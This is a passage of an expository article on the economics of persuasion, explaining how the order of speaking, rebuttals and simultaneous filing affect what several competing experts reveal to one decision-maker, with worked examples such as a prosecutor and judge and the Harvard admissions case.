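# Order of moves and rights of rebuttal when several parties try to persuade one decision-maker

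## Senders, receivers and the order of speaking

When several parties try to persuade one decision-maker, someone has to settle who speaks first, who speaks last and who may answer whom. Courts do this through rules of procedure and parliaments through standing orders. A manager who calls in two consultants also does it, often without thinking about it. Economists, lawyers and psychologists have studied how such rules affect the outcome. More recently, researchers who have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge have studied this too.

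The group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard University, accusing it of discriminating against Asian-American applicants, and each side hired an economist to analyse the admissions data. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, point out that the two economists used the same data but reached vastly different conclusions because they chose different statistical models. Each then released rebuttals of the other's reports. Neither had secret facts, so what the court learned depended on which analyses they chose to run, and each could choose after reading the other's filings.

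Economists would call the two experts *senders*, parties who supply information or arguments and care about the decision. The court is the *receiver*, the decision-maker whom the senders try to persuade. The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision but that the receiver does not know, in this case whether Harvard discriminated.

### Beliefs and how they move

The receiver starts with a *prior* belief, a probability for each possible state, and ends with a *posterior* belief, the probability she holds after hearing the evidence. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) illustrates this change with an urn that holds six red balls and four green in one state, and four red and six green in the other. Suppose the receiver thinks both states equally likely and draws a ball. A green ball raises her belief in the mostly green urn from 0.5 to 0.6, and a red ball lowers it to 0.4.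 Drawing a ball is a *test*, a procedure that gives results with known probabilities in each state (economists also say "experiment" or "signal").

Before the draw each colour is equally likely, so her posterior will on average be 0.5, the same as her prior. For any test, and any receiver who updates by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability), the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals the prior. Economists call replacing one belief with several possible beliefs in this way *splitting* a belief. No sender can therefore shift such a receiver's belief in one direction on average. Persuasion may still work, because senders care about what the receiver does, and her action need not change in proportion to her belief.

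To predict what senders will do, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of plans, one for each party, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Where the parties move in turn, theorists find it by reasoning backward from the last move. They work out what the receiver will do at each belief she might hold, then what the last sender will do given how she will decide, then what the sender before will do given both, and so on back to the first speaker. An early speaker in these models therefore anticipates every later reply when choosing a move.

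### Three kinds of communication

How far a sender can change the receiver's belief depends on what he is free to say, and most of the theory uses one of three assumptions about this.

In Bayesian persuasion, senders openly choose tests and cannot hide or falsify the results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that gave the model its name, gives the example of a soft-drink maker that holds a public taste test. The company decides how to run the tasting, but everybody sees which cup wins. Drug trials come close to this, since a company must register the design before it enrols any patients.

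In *verifiable disclosure*, senders may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost than some competing models. Even if the figures are all accurate, the buyer should wonder about the models missing from the chart. A salesman with good figures would show them, so a wary buyer treats silence as bad news. If all buyers did so, sellers would have little to gain from silence. However, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), reviewing earlier laboratory work in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, report that senders of verifiable information typically disclose less than the theory predicts, partly because receivers are not sceptical enough of silence.

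In *cheap talk*, senders give no proof of their claims and face no direct penalty for making them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who tells a company whether her ability is high or low. The company wants an able person in its demanding job and a less able one in its undemanding job. If Sally wants the same match, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

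In the case between these two, Sally would like the company to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so much abler that she lands in a job she can't handle. Precise claims aren't credible here, because she would shade them upward, but vague ones can be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the sender in such a setting in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges must be wide enough that claiming the next one up would exaggerate more than she wants to. There is also always an equilibrium in which the company ignores whatever Sally says and she, knowing this, talks at random. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is an absurd prediction when the two sides' interests agree, because people who share a language start from what words usually mean.

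Fréchette and colleagues sort the three models by whether the receiver can check a claim and whether the sender can commit in advance to a way of reporting. In cheap talk, neither is possible. In disclosure, the receiver can check claims but the sender can't commit. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits fully, and in theory it should then not matter whether the receiver can check his messages.

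### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example of Bayesian persuasion, from Kamenica and Gentzkow, has one sender, a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds the two errors equally, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness) and must by law report its full outcome.

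The judge always acquits if there is no investigation. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation lies between these extremes. It always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, but for an innocent one it gives "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7.

In an example with 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. The judge knows how the investigation works. When she sees "innocent", her belief in guilt falls to 0 and she acquits. When she sees "guilty", she knows that half of the 60 defendants with that result are guilty, so her belief is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. The prosecutor has split her initial belief of 0.3 into 0, with probability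 0.4, and 0.5, with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. He obtains a conviction with probability 0.6, even though the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent.

No other investigation can give the prosecutor a higher conviction rate. Every conviction needs a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, and beliefs must average 0.3, so if *p* is the probability of conviction, 0.5 × *p* can be at most 0.3, and *p* at most 0.6. By the same reasoning, the highest attainable conviction rate for any prior below one half is twice the prior. His investigation reaches this limit because the judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence and convicts when her belief is just high enough.

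If the judge acquitted everyone without any investigation, she would be right in seventy cases out of a hundred. With the prosecutor's investigation, she rightly convicts thirty people and rightly acquits forty, so she is still right in seventy. The investigation gives her real information, but it doesn't increase the number of correct verdicts, which is how she measures success. This is the clearest reason to want a second sender with different interests.

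In the same case, the other two kinds of communication produce fewer convictions. If the prosecutor knows the truth but can offer only his word, he says "guilty" every time, so the judge learns nothing and never convicts. If he instead has proof whenever the defendant is guilty, and can show it or keep it back, he always shows it. The judge then infers innocence when he shows none, and she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor needs commitment to reach 60 per cent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game would give the sender more than theirs does.

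To argue that the commitment is realistic for prosecutors, they cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 US Supreme Court ruling that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They concede that the example also requires the prosecutor to control what evidence comes into existence, and that an unexpected witness would undermine that control.

A more obvious complaint is that judges do not treat the two errors as equal. If the judge's threshold rises to 0.9, the same arithmetic gives a conviction rate of at most one third, still above 30 per cent. Robertson found that when a judge gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, the prosecutor gains from persuasion even if her aversion to that loss is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it. That condition matters because an investigation built to produce a belief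 of exactly 0.5 wins no convictions from a judge who requires 0.6. The prosecutor also has to know the judge's prior, an assumption that *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops.

Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the model predicts. In the one-sender part of the experiment in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, senders used a noisy test and receivers followed its suggestions, which Wu and Ye count as strong support. Fréchette and colleagues, who also ran the prosecutor example with paid subjects, confirmed the main qualitative predictions but found that fully committed senders conveyed more information when their messages were verifiable than when they were not, a difference the theory rules out. Some senders seem to have behaved as if they could not commit. The 0.6 is best read as an upper limit for a sender who fully understands his position.

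### What it means to reveal more

Comparing speaking orders requires a way to tell whether one brings out more information than another. The usual standard goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which credits the idea to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One test is *more informative* than another if it is at least as useful to every receiver, whatever decision the receiver faces.

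Equivalently, the less informative test is a garbled copy of the other, meaning that someone who held only the better test's result could produce the worse one by adding random noise. For example, the prosecutor's investigation is a garbled copy of one that always finds the truth, because leaving every "guilty" result alone and changing each "innocent" to "guilty" with probability 3/7 reproduces it.

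Tamuz notes that many pairs of tests cannot be ranked by how informative they are. One example is the prosecutor's investigation and a search that finds conclusive proof against half of the guilty and otherwise finds nothing. An official who will release a prisoner only when certain of innocence can use the investigation but not the search. An official who will impose an irreversible punishment only when certain of guilt can use the search but not the investigation. Neither test is more informative than the other, and the same can be true of two speaking orders.

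*Full revelation* is at the top of the scale, where the receiver learns the state, or at least all that the senders know of it. When several senders choose tests, information moves only toward full revelation because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) stress in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, a sender can always add to what the others reveal but can never take any of it away.

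### Speaking at once, in turn and in reply

In a *simultaneous protocol*, senders commit to what they say without seeing what the others say in that round. They need not speak at the same time, so two expert reports that reach a court a week apart are simultaneous if neither expert has read the other's before filing. In a *sequential protocol*, each sender sees what earlier senders said before speaking. A *rebuttal* is a further turn for a sender after an opponent has spoken. In the order prosecution, defence, prosecution, for example, the prosecution has both the first and the last word.

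Anyone designing such a procedure has to ask whether speaking last is an advantage. A sender has a *last-mover advantage* if he does better by speaking last than by speaking earlier, other things equal. The last speaker can answer everything the others have said, and nobody can answer him. This may not help him, because earlier speakers anticipate it and may choose their evidence so that he has nothing worth adding.

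That question concerns the senders, but the receiver will care more about whether speaking in turn brings out as much information as speaking at once. According to Li and Norman, letting later senders see what came before constrains what they can do with it, but also lets them target their own disclosures opportunistically. Order can change what information comes out even when every sender is free to reveal everything.

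If a sender can put his whole case into one turn, it is not obvious what an extra round of reply would add. A reply is much easier to justify when turns are short or when an opponent may raise something the sender could not have foreseen.

### Strategic and psychological effects of order

Order could matter strategically, because senders adapt to what they have heard or expect to hear later. It could also matter psychologically, because listeners give different weight to early and late speech, regardless of content. Experiments have found both extra weight on what came first (a *primacy effect*) and extra weight on what came last (a *recency effect*).

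The models described so far allow only the strategic kind, in which order matters by changing which evidence the senders bring, and Tamuz gives the formula that explains why. For pieces of evidence that are independent once the state is fixed, the logarithm of the receiver's final odds is the logarithm of her prior odds plus one term for each piece, and a sum is the same in any order. The judge's prior of 0.3 gives odds of 3:7. Suppose a fingerprint multiplies the odds of guilt by four and an alibi witness halves them. If the fingerprint comes first, the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7 and then to 6:7. If the alibi comes first, they go to 3:14 and then to 12:14, which is also 6:7, so she ends just short of conviction in both cases.

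This suggests a way to tell the two effects apart. An experimenter can keep the speeches word for word the same and swap their order, so that any change in the verdict comes from how the listener responds to the order. Speakers who change what they say when the order changes are acting strategically. In an ordinary trial both can happen at once, and a record of which side won is not enough to separate them.

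The remedies also differ. If each expert must file a report before seeing the other's, neither can tailor their report to the other's, but the judge still has to read one of them first.

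## Experts who choose their tests in turn

The two economists in the Harvard case were Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, for Students for Fair Admissions, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, for Harvard. In the newspaper report that Li and Norman quote, Arcidiacono says his model of the admissions process proves discrimination, and Card says his proves there was none. Li and Norman treat the case as one of Bayesian persuasion because the two men shared their data and designed their own analyses.

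Bayesian persuasion doesn't fit this setting exactly, because it assumes that the receiver sees every test a sender runs, whereas an economist can try ten statistical models and report one. But an opponent with the same data can run the other nine himself, so the economist gains less by hiding them than he would if the data were secret.

### The game

In Li and Norman's model, any number of senders speak in a fixed order to one receiver. There are finitely many states and actions. Nobody knows the state, all share the same prior, and each knows what the others want. On his turn, each sender sees the earlier tests and adds one of his own, which can range from uninformative to fully revealing the state. Tests cost nothing. After the last turn, the receiver sees every test and every result, then chooses an action.

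A later sender can aim his test at particular results of earlier tests. Li and Norman show this by drawing a strip of length one for each state. A test cuts each strip into labelled pieces, and its result is the label at a randomly chosen point on the true state's strip. The prosecutor's investigation from the previous section labels the whole "guilty" strip "guilty". It labels 3/7 of the "innocent" strip "guilty" and the other 4/7 "innocent". A defender who speaks next can cut these pieces further, but he can't join any of them back together. If he cuts only the pieces labelled "guilty", he is in effect waiting for a bad result and then ordering a second test.

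Each sender can therefore decide separately, for each belief that earlier tests might produce, whether to leave it alone or split it.

### Working back to the stable beliefs

The receiver's action depends only on her final belief, so the first step is to find the beliefs at which she switches actions. In the prosecutor example, the judge acquits if she puts the probability of guilt below 0.5 and convicts if she puts it above, so only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1 matter. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and each action is best over some polygon inside it. The beliefs that matter are the corners of these polygons.

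The other beliefs can be ignored because the last sender loses nothing by using only the corners. Suppose he leaves the judge at 0.4, where she acquits. He could instead split 0.4 into 0, with probability 0.2, and 0.5, with probability 0.8. At 0.5 she is indifferent, and Li and Norman assume that she then does what the last sender prefers. If he prefers conviction, she convicts at 0.5 and the split helps him. If he prefers acquittal, she acquits at both beliefs and nobody's payoff changes.

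The second step is to list the corners that the last sender would not split, called the *stable beliefs* for the last turn. They always include certainty about each state, because nobody can split a certain belief.

The second-to-last sender may as well choose beliefs from the list, because the last sender will split any other belief into beliefs that are on it. The second-to-last sender then strikes off any belief that he would rather split into others on the list. Neither of the last two senders will split the beliefs that remain. Each earlier sender does the same, back to the first speaker, so the list can shrink at each step but never grow.

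Li and Norman define the list recursively. The set *X*ₙ consists of the corners that the last of *n* senders would not split. For each earlier sender *i*, *X*ᵢ consists of the beliefs in *X*ᵢ₊₁ that sender *i* likes at least as well as every way of splitting them into other members of *X*ᵢ₊₁. *X*₁ is the list for the whole game.

### Why one speaker is enough

Once the list is complete, the first sender chooses his favorite split of the prior into stable beliefs, and the later senders add no information. Li and Norman call this a one-step equilibrium. They prove that every equilibrium has the same outcome as some one-step equilibrium, meaning that the receiver takes the same actions in the same states with the same probabilities.

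The proof starts from an equilibrium in which several senders run tests, and has the first sender run all of those tests himself while the others stay silent, so the receiver ends up with the same beliefs. If a later sender then runs a test, the others respond as they would have to that deviation in the original equilibrium, so deviating benefits him no more than it would have there.

Later senders still matter a great deal, because their preferences determine which beliefs the first sender can expect them to leave unchanged. The first sender may report more completely because a later expert could respond, even if that expert ends up adding nothing.

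The outcome is also unique for almost all preferences. There can be more than one outcome only if some sender is exactly indifferent between options that lead the receiver to act differently, which would have zero probability if payoffs were drawn at random. Speaking orders can therefore be compared by the single outcome each produces.

Wenhao Wu, an economist at ShanghaiTech University, independently reached much the same result. In *Sequential Bayesian persuasion*, Wu (2023) calls an equilibrium in which at most one sender provides any real information a *silent equilibrium*, and proves that one always exists. He finds it by a geometric method called recursive concavification. He plots the last sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and stretches a cord over the top of the graph. The cord's height at any belief is the most this sender can get by splitting that belief. For the prosecutor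 alone, the cord rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at belief 0 to a height of 1 at belief 0.5. At belief 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate found earlier. With several senders, Wu works out how the last sender's splitting changes the previous sender's payoff, stretches a cord over that new graph, and repeats the step for each earlier sender until he reaches the first.

Wu (2021), in a working paper also titled *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, objects to Li and Norman's breaking every tie in the last sender's favor, because this rules out some interesting equilibria. In his example, a firm may enter a market alone, ally with one of two incumbents, or stay out. The incumbent who speaks first can earn 14/3, compared with 3 from revealing everything, but only if the firm chooses him with probability 3/5 when it is indifferent between the two alliances. In another example, one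 equilibrium has an outcome that no silent equilibrium can reach.

In both examples, two actions give the receiver exactly the same payoff in every state. Slightly different payoffs would remove the tie, and Li and Norman's result covers only preferences without such coincidences. Wu's published version comes close to their result, showing that with two senders and finitely many actions, one can consider only silent equilibria without loss of generality, again leaving coincidences aside.

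### A prosecutor and a defender

Wu's early draft *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (2018) adds to the prosecutor example a defence attorney who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3.

Suppose the prosecutor speaks first and the attorney last. A "guilty" result from the prosecutor's old investigation put the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5, and she convicted. Now she can't convict at 0.5 in equilibrium. If she did, the attorney could run a test that moved her belief to either 0.49 or 1, and she would acquit 98 per cent of the time. She therefore acquits at 0.5, and the old investigation no longer produces any convictions.

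If the prosecutor aimed higher and left her at 0.6, the attorney would move her to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to 1 with probability 0.2, so she would convict only one time in five. Starting from 0.3, the prosecutor can bring her to 0.6 at most half the time, which gives him a conviction rate of 10 per cent. Revealing the truth gives him 30 per cent, which is the best he can do, so he reveals everything.

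Now the attorney speaks first. If he says nothing, the prosecutor runs the old investigation and wins 60 per cent of cases, so 40 per cent of defendants are acquitted. If the attorney reveals the truth, 70 per cent are acquitted, so he too reveals everything.

The outcome depends on whether a belief of 0.5 is stable. It is not, because whichever side loses the tie at 0.5 gets nothing there, and would get its way half the time by splitting that belief into 0 and 1. Only certainty is stable, so in either order the judge convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, and neither side gains by speaking last. With the prosecutor alone, the judge was right in 70 cases out of 100, and is now right in all of them.

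Wu proves more generally that full revelation is an equilibrium whenever two senders' payoffs always add up to the same total. The 2021 version extends this to games with additional senders, whatever their preferences. With two senders, the cord over the last sender's payoff is by construction a curve that bulges upward. His opponent gets the fixed total minus that curve, so the opponent's payoff sags in the middle. The opponent therefore does best at the extremes, where the decision-maker is certain.

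Wu and Ye tested this prediction with paid subjects. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the receiver had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from it. The first sender earned money if she guessed red and the second if she guessed blue. Each sender could choose a perfect detector, no detector, or a noisy one that sometimes erred in his favour. The first sender's noisy detector always reported a red ball correctly but reported one in five blue balls as red. The second sender's made the opposite error, reporting one in five red balls as blue.

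If the first sender uses the noisy detector and the second sender doesn't respond, the receiver guesses red 44 per cent of the time. If the second sender answers a red result with his own noisy detector and the receiver reasons correctly, the figure falls to 24 per cent. With the perfect detector it is 30 per cent, so in theory the first sender should use that one.

The second sender made the receiver better informed, but far from fully informed. Most of the added information came from the second sender's own test rather than from greater candour by the first, so with ordinary people an opponent seems to be useful mainly for what he adds himself. First senders chose the noisy detector less often than lone senders had, but it was still their most common choice. Wu and Ye attribute this to mistakes later in the game. Second senders did not always choose the best response and receivers did not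 always draw the right conclusion, so first senders earned about the same from the noisy detector as from the perfect one. The theory's prediction that the second expert stays silent depends on the first expert trusting everyone after him to play well.

### Opponents who can agree on a compromise

Wu's 2021 paper shows by example that full revelation is not guaranteed when two senders rank the outcomes in opposite ways. The payoffs would fit a committee that must reject a programme, run a pilot, or introduce it everywhere. An opponent of the programme gets 4 from rejection, 3 from a pilot and 0 from full introduction, while a supporter gets 0, 3 and 4. The committee initially puts the probability that the programme works at exactly 2/3. It rejects the programme if that probability is below 1/3, introduces it everywhere if it is above 2/3, and runs a pilot in between.

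When the opponent speaks first, he chooses a test that moves the committee's probability that the programme works from 2/3 to either 1/3 or 1, with equal chance. The supporter adds no further information in either case. The committee runs a pilot at 1/3 and introduces the programme at 1, which gives the opponent an average payoff of 1.5. Full revelation would give him only 4/3, because the programme works two times in three. Both advisers prefer the pilot to an even gamble between the extremes, so the committee remains uncertain in some cases.

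If the supporter speaks first, the committee learns nothing. It is indifferent at 2/3 between a pilot and full introduction, and it chooses the pilot when the opponent speaks last. The supporter gets 3 from the pilot and would get 8/3 from revealing the truth, so he keeps quiet. The opponent also gets 3, and any split would lower his payoff.

Here each adviser has a last-mover advantage. The opponent gets 3 by speaking last and 1.5 by speaking first, while the supporter gets 3.5 by speaking last and 3 by speaking first. Both also prefer to speak last when the committee's prior is 0.6, so the result does not depend on the committee starting out exactly undecided. The committee should want the opponent to speak first, because it learns nothing when the supporter speaks first.

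### When speaking last backfires

In an example from Li and Norman, one sender would rather not move last. The two senders, here called Ana and Ben, address a receiver who has four possible actions. There are two possible states, and the receiver switches actions when the probability she assigns to one of them crosses 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

If Ana were the only expert, she would leave the beliefs 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 as they are and split all others, including 2/3. If Ben were the only expert, he would leave only 0, 2/3 and 1 as they are. He gets his lowest possible payoff at 1/3 and at 1/2. The receiver's prior is 0.8.

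| Who speaks | The receiver's final belief |
|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1/2 (probability 0.4) or 1 (0.6) |
| Ben alone | 2/3 (probability 0.6) or 1 (0.4) |
| Ana, then Ben | 2/3 (probability 0.6) or 1 (0.4) |
| Ben, then Ana | 0 (probability 0.2) or 1 (0.8) |

When Ana speaks last, Ben would like to leave the receiver with a belief of 2/3, but he knows Ana would then run a test that moves it to either 1/2 or 1. Ben dislikes every uncertain belief that Ana would leave alone. He does better by telling the receiver everything, so he does.

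When Ben speaks last, Ana can't have the split she would choose alone, because if she left the receiver at a probability of 1/2, Ben would split that into 0 and 2/3. So she chooses 2/3 and 1 instead, and Ben adds nothing. The receiver learns less than she would from Ana alone. Adding noise to Ana's preferred test would reproduce this outcome, since splitting 2/3 further into 1/2 and 1 gives the probabilities in the first row.

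Ana cannot gain by speaking last, whatever her payoffs. Any sender can reveal the truth on their turn, and nobody can undo it. When Ana speaks first and Ben second, neither chooses to reveal it, so neither is worse off than under full revelation. The truth is fully revealed when Ana speaks last, so she does at least as well by speaking first, and strictly better unless she is indifferent between the two outcomes.

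When Ana speaks last, she can't credibly promise to leave the receiver at 2/3. She would gain if Ben believed the promise, but once he has brought the receiver to 2/3, she gains by breaking it. Speaking first removes that temptation. By the same argument, Ben does at least as well by speaking last. So the two experts agree that Ana should speak first and Ben last, which is the order the receiver should avoid.

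In his 2018 draft, Wu constructs a similar case in which one sender prefers to speak last against one opponent and first against another. He notes that a late speaker can adjust what others have revealed, while an early speaker sets a minimum that nobody can lower. The more valuable advantage depends on the opponent, so he recommends examining speaking orders case by case.

A receiver who doesn't know the senders' preferences well enough to choose their order can try to choose the experts instead. Li and Norman show that full revelation is the only outcome, in any order, if at every doubtful corner belief at least one sender would prefer the receiver to know the truth. The prosecutor and the attorney meet this condition at 0.5, but the committee's two advisers don't, because at 1/3 both would rather the committee choose a pilot than know the truth.

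### Adding an expert

In Li and Norman's model, whether adding an expert produces more information depends on where in the order the new expert speaks. They remark that one might defend a free press or the English common law on the intuitive ground that more experts mean more information.

An added expert who speaks before everyone else can't make the outcome less informative. The list of stable beliefs for the later turns stays the same, and the new expert can only remove beliefs from it. The result is stronger with two states, where the new outcome is always at least as informative as the old one. With three or more states, the two outcomes may be impossible to rank. Li and Norman compare outcomes only by information that can affect the receiver's action, so extra detail that would never change her action doesn't count.

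Adding an expert who speaks last can leave the receiver knowing less. Adding Ben after Ana, for example, moves the receiver from the first row of the table to the third. Li and Norman explain in their slides that earlier senders may hold back to avoid provoking a more drastic disclosure by the newcomer. If Ben is added before Ana instead, the receiver learns the whole truth.

Adding an expert in the middle of the order can harm or help the receiver. If Ana is followed by a third sender who dislikes every split and so never adds anything, inserting Ben between them has the same bad effect as adding him at the end. But inserting an expert who wants the receiver to know the truth helps, because he will reveal everything wherever he speaks.

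### Extra turns

The experts in the Harvard case each filed more than one report, and trials and debates commonly allow several rounds. Li and Norman prove that the stable beliefs depend only on the order of the senders' last turns, so earlier turns make no difference. For example, a game with the order 1-2-3-3-2 has the same stable beliefs as one with the order 1-3-2.

To prove this, suppose sender 2 has an early turn and a late one, and consider a belief that everyone speaking after his early turn, including himself, would leave unchanged. On his late turn he could make any split into stable beliefs that he could make on his early turn, and by assumption he doesn't want to. So his early turn removes nothing from the list of stable beliefs.

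A sender doesn't gain by holding something back on an early turn to avoid provoking an opponent and releasing it later, because in equilibrium the opponent foresees this. Nor does he need an extra turn to respond to what the opponent says, since he can do that on his last turn, when he can say as much as he likes.

A right of reply can still do harm, because it can change who speaks last. If Ana gets a rebuttal, the parties speak in the order Ana, Ben, Ana. The order of last turns is then Ben, then Ana, and the receiver learns everything. This makes Ana worse off than she was without the rebuttal, unless she is indifferent between the two outcomes. If Ben then gets a reply, the order of last turns is Ana, then Ben, and the receiver is back to beliefs of 2/3 and 1. Further rounds only switch the outcome between these two.

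Early turns are redundant, with one exception. The stable beliefs limit what can happen, but the first speaker chooses how to split the prior into them. An extra turn at the start can therefore be valuable to a sender who also keeps his later turn. If he gives up the later turn in exchange, the order of last turns changes and he may be worse off.

Li and Norman illustrate this with three equally likely states, such as three suspects, one of whom committed a crime. The stable beliefs are certainty about each suspect, an even chance between the first and the second, and an even chance between the second and the third. Sender 1 most wants the receiver to see an even chance between the second and third suspects, so if he moves first, he runs a test that shows only whether the first suspect did it. Sender 2 most wants her to see an even chance between the first and second, so if he moves first,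 he runs a test that shows only whether the third suspect did it. Whoever moves first gets an average payoff of 2/3, and the other sender gets −1/3.

Neither test is more informative than the other, so not all receivers would want the same sender to go first. The exception disappears when there are only two states. It also disappears when the prior is stable, because the first sender is then content to say nothing.

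The result that replies are redundant applies to a receiver who follows Bayes's rule. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one Bayes's rule prescribes. A single sender never gains by giving information in stages to a Bayesian receiver, but he does gain with this receiver in many of the settings economists have studied. He therefore has a reason to want extra turns, but his gain is hardly a reason for the receiver to grant them.

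Li and Norman don't conclude that courts should abolish rebuttals. Their model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants and that a sender can convey any amount of information in a single turn. They think repeated rounds can be justified only by private information or by limits on how complex a single argument can be. Some models of cheap talk show that a reply can help the receiver when advisers know things they can't prove. The Harvard case illustrates the limit on complexity, since neither economist could have fit every reasonable analysis of the admissions data, and a reply to each of the other's analyses, into a single report.

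## The same experts choosing at the same time

To keep experts from tailoring their reports to each other, a court could order both to file on the same day, before either had read the other's. Gentzkow and Kamenica analyze such a rule in a model like the sequential one, except that the senders all choose at the same time and may withhold an unwelcome result. But the receiver knows which tests everyone ran, and the outcomes are the same as if she saw every result.

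With two or more senders, a set of final beliefs can arise in equilibrium if and only if no sender wants to split any of them. A sender who wanted to split one would add a test that does so. If no sender wants to, they can all run the same test. None of them can then reduce what the receiver learns by dropping out, because the others are still running it, and none wants to add anything.

A belief meets this condition when every sender would leave it alone if he were the only expert. This is stricter than the condition for a stable belief in the sequential game, which counts only the splits that later senders would leave alone. When everyone chooses at once, nobody can respond, so every split counts.

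### How a reply can deter disclosure

In the example from the previous section, Ana alone would leave the beliefs 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 as they are, and Ben alone would leave 0, 2/3 and 1. Only 0 and 1 are on both lists, so the receiver learns the truth if the two choose at the same time. When Ana spoke first and Ben last, the receiver ended at 2/3 more than half the time.

When the receiver's belief is 2/3, Ana would like to run a test that moves it to 1/2 with probability 2/3 or to 1 with probability 1/3. In the sequential game, Ben would respond to a belief of 1/2 with a test that moves it to 0 with probability 1/4 or to 2/3 with probability 3/4. After both tests, the receiver would be back at 2/3 half the time and would know the truth the other half. Ana prefers 2/3 to the truth, so she leaves the belief at 2/3.

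If Ben has to choose his test without seeing Ana's, he can't respond to it. Ana therefore makes the split, so the receiver's belief can't stay at 2/3 in equilibrium. It can't stay at 1/2 either, because Ben would split that belief if he expected Ana to leave the receiver there. In this example, the prospect of a reply deters Ana from disclosing more, although people usually defend a right of reply as a way to bring out more information.

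Simultaneous filing also changes the outcome for the committee that had to reject a programme, run a pilot or introduce it everywhere. When the supporter speaks first, he says nothing, so the committee's belief stays at 2/3 and it runs a pilot, which gives him a payoff of 3. He could get 4 by running a test that almost always moved the belief to just above 2/3, where the committee would introduce the programme. He doesn't, because the opponent would then run a further test that moved the belief to either 2/3 or 1, and the committee would nearly always end up running a pilot. If both file at once, the opponent can't respond, so the supporter would gain from his test and the belief can't stay at 2/3. Similar reasoning rules out every other uncertain belief, so the committee learns the truth.

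| Procedure | Committee's final belief | Opponent's payoff | Supporter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent, then supporter | 1/3 or 1, with equal chance | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Supporter, then opponent | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both at once | 0 (probability 1/3) or 1 (2/3) | 4/3 | 8/3 |

Both advisers do worse when they file at the same time than when they file in sequence, whichever goes first. Both would welcome a rule that let one of them read the other's report first, but the committee should refuse it.

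### What holds in general

Li and Norman prove that, for almost all preferences, no equilibrium of the simultaneous game is less informative than the outcome of the sequential game. When there are only two states and the sequential game has a single outcome, they prove the stronger result that every equilibrium of the simultaneous game is at least as informative as that outcome. Both results cover only equilibria in *pure strategies*, in which each sender chooses one test rather than picking among several at random.

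To see why the two-state result holds, suppose the sequential game ends with the receiver at 0.2 or 0.8, but some simultaneous equilibrium could leave her at 0.5. No sender then wants to split 0.5, so that belief would also be stable if they spoke in turn. The first speaker likes 0.5 at least as well as a gamble between 0.2 and 0.8, so he could sometimes leave her at 0.5 instead and be no worse off. The sequential game would then have a second outcome, which contradicts the assumption that it ends only at 0.2 or 0.8. Simultaneous play must therefore leave her at 0.2 or below, or at 0.8 or above, which is at least as close to certainty.

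Their test for full revelation is whether, at each doubtful corner belief, at least one sender would rather the receiver knew the truth. The test also works for simultaneous games and for games that mix the two procedures. Passing it is sufficient for full revelation but not necessary. The committee's advisers fail it, but simultaneous filing still reveals the truth.

With three or more states, the simultaneous and sequential outcomes may be impossible to rank, and the receiver may then do worse when the senders move simultaneously. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case with two unknown facts, one a hundred times more important to the receiver than the other. Both senders want her to learn the important fact and stay unsure about the trivial one. If each expects the other to reveal the trivial fact, neither can prevent it, and neither then gains by revealing the important one. In one equilibrium,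 therefore, the receiver learns only the trivial fact, although all three would be better off if she learned only the important one. If the senders spoke in turn, the first would reveal only the important fact, and the second would not want to add anything.

The simultaneous game often has several equilibria, so its outcome is harder to predict than that of the sequential game. Full revelation is always an equilibrium, because once one sender reveals everything, the others can't change the outcome. But it is not a very believable prediction when every sender would rather reveal nothing.

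Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the range with a variant of the prosecutor example. The defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only doubt is whether the intelligence service obtained the confession lawfully or by torture. The two attorneys disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn about the service's methods, so both may withhold information even when they file simultaneously. If this shared concern is moderately strong (*c* = 16 in the paper's notation), the judge's final belief that the confession was lawful can be any probability up to 1/4 or from 3/4 upward. If her initial belief is 0.3, the least informative equilibrium leaves it at 1/4 nine times in ten and at 3/4 otherwise. The judge is then right 75 per cent of the time, and both attorneys like this equilibrium at least as much as any other.

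### Why the last speaker likes to speak in turn

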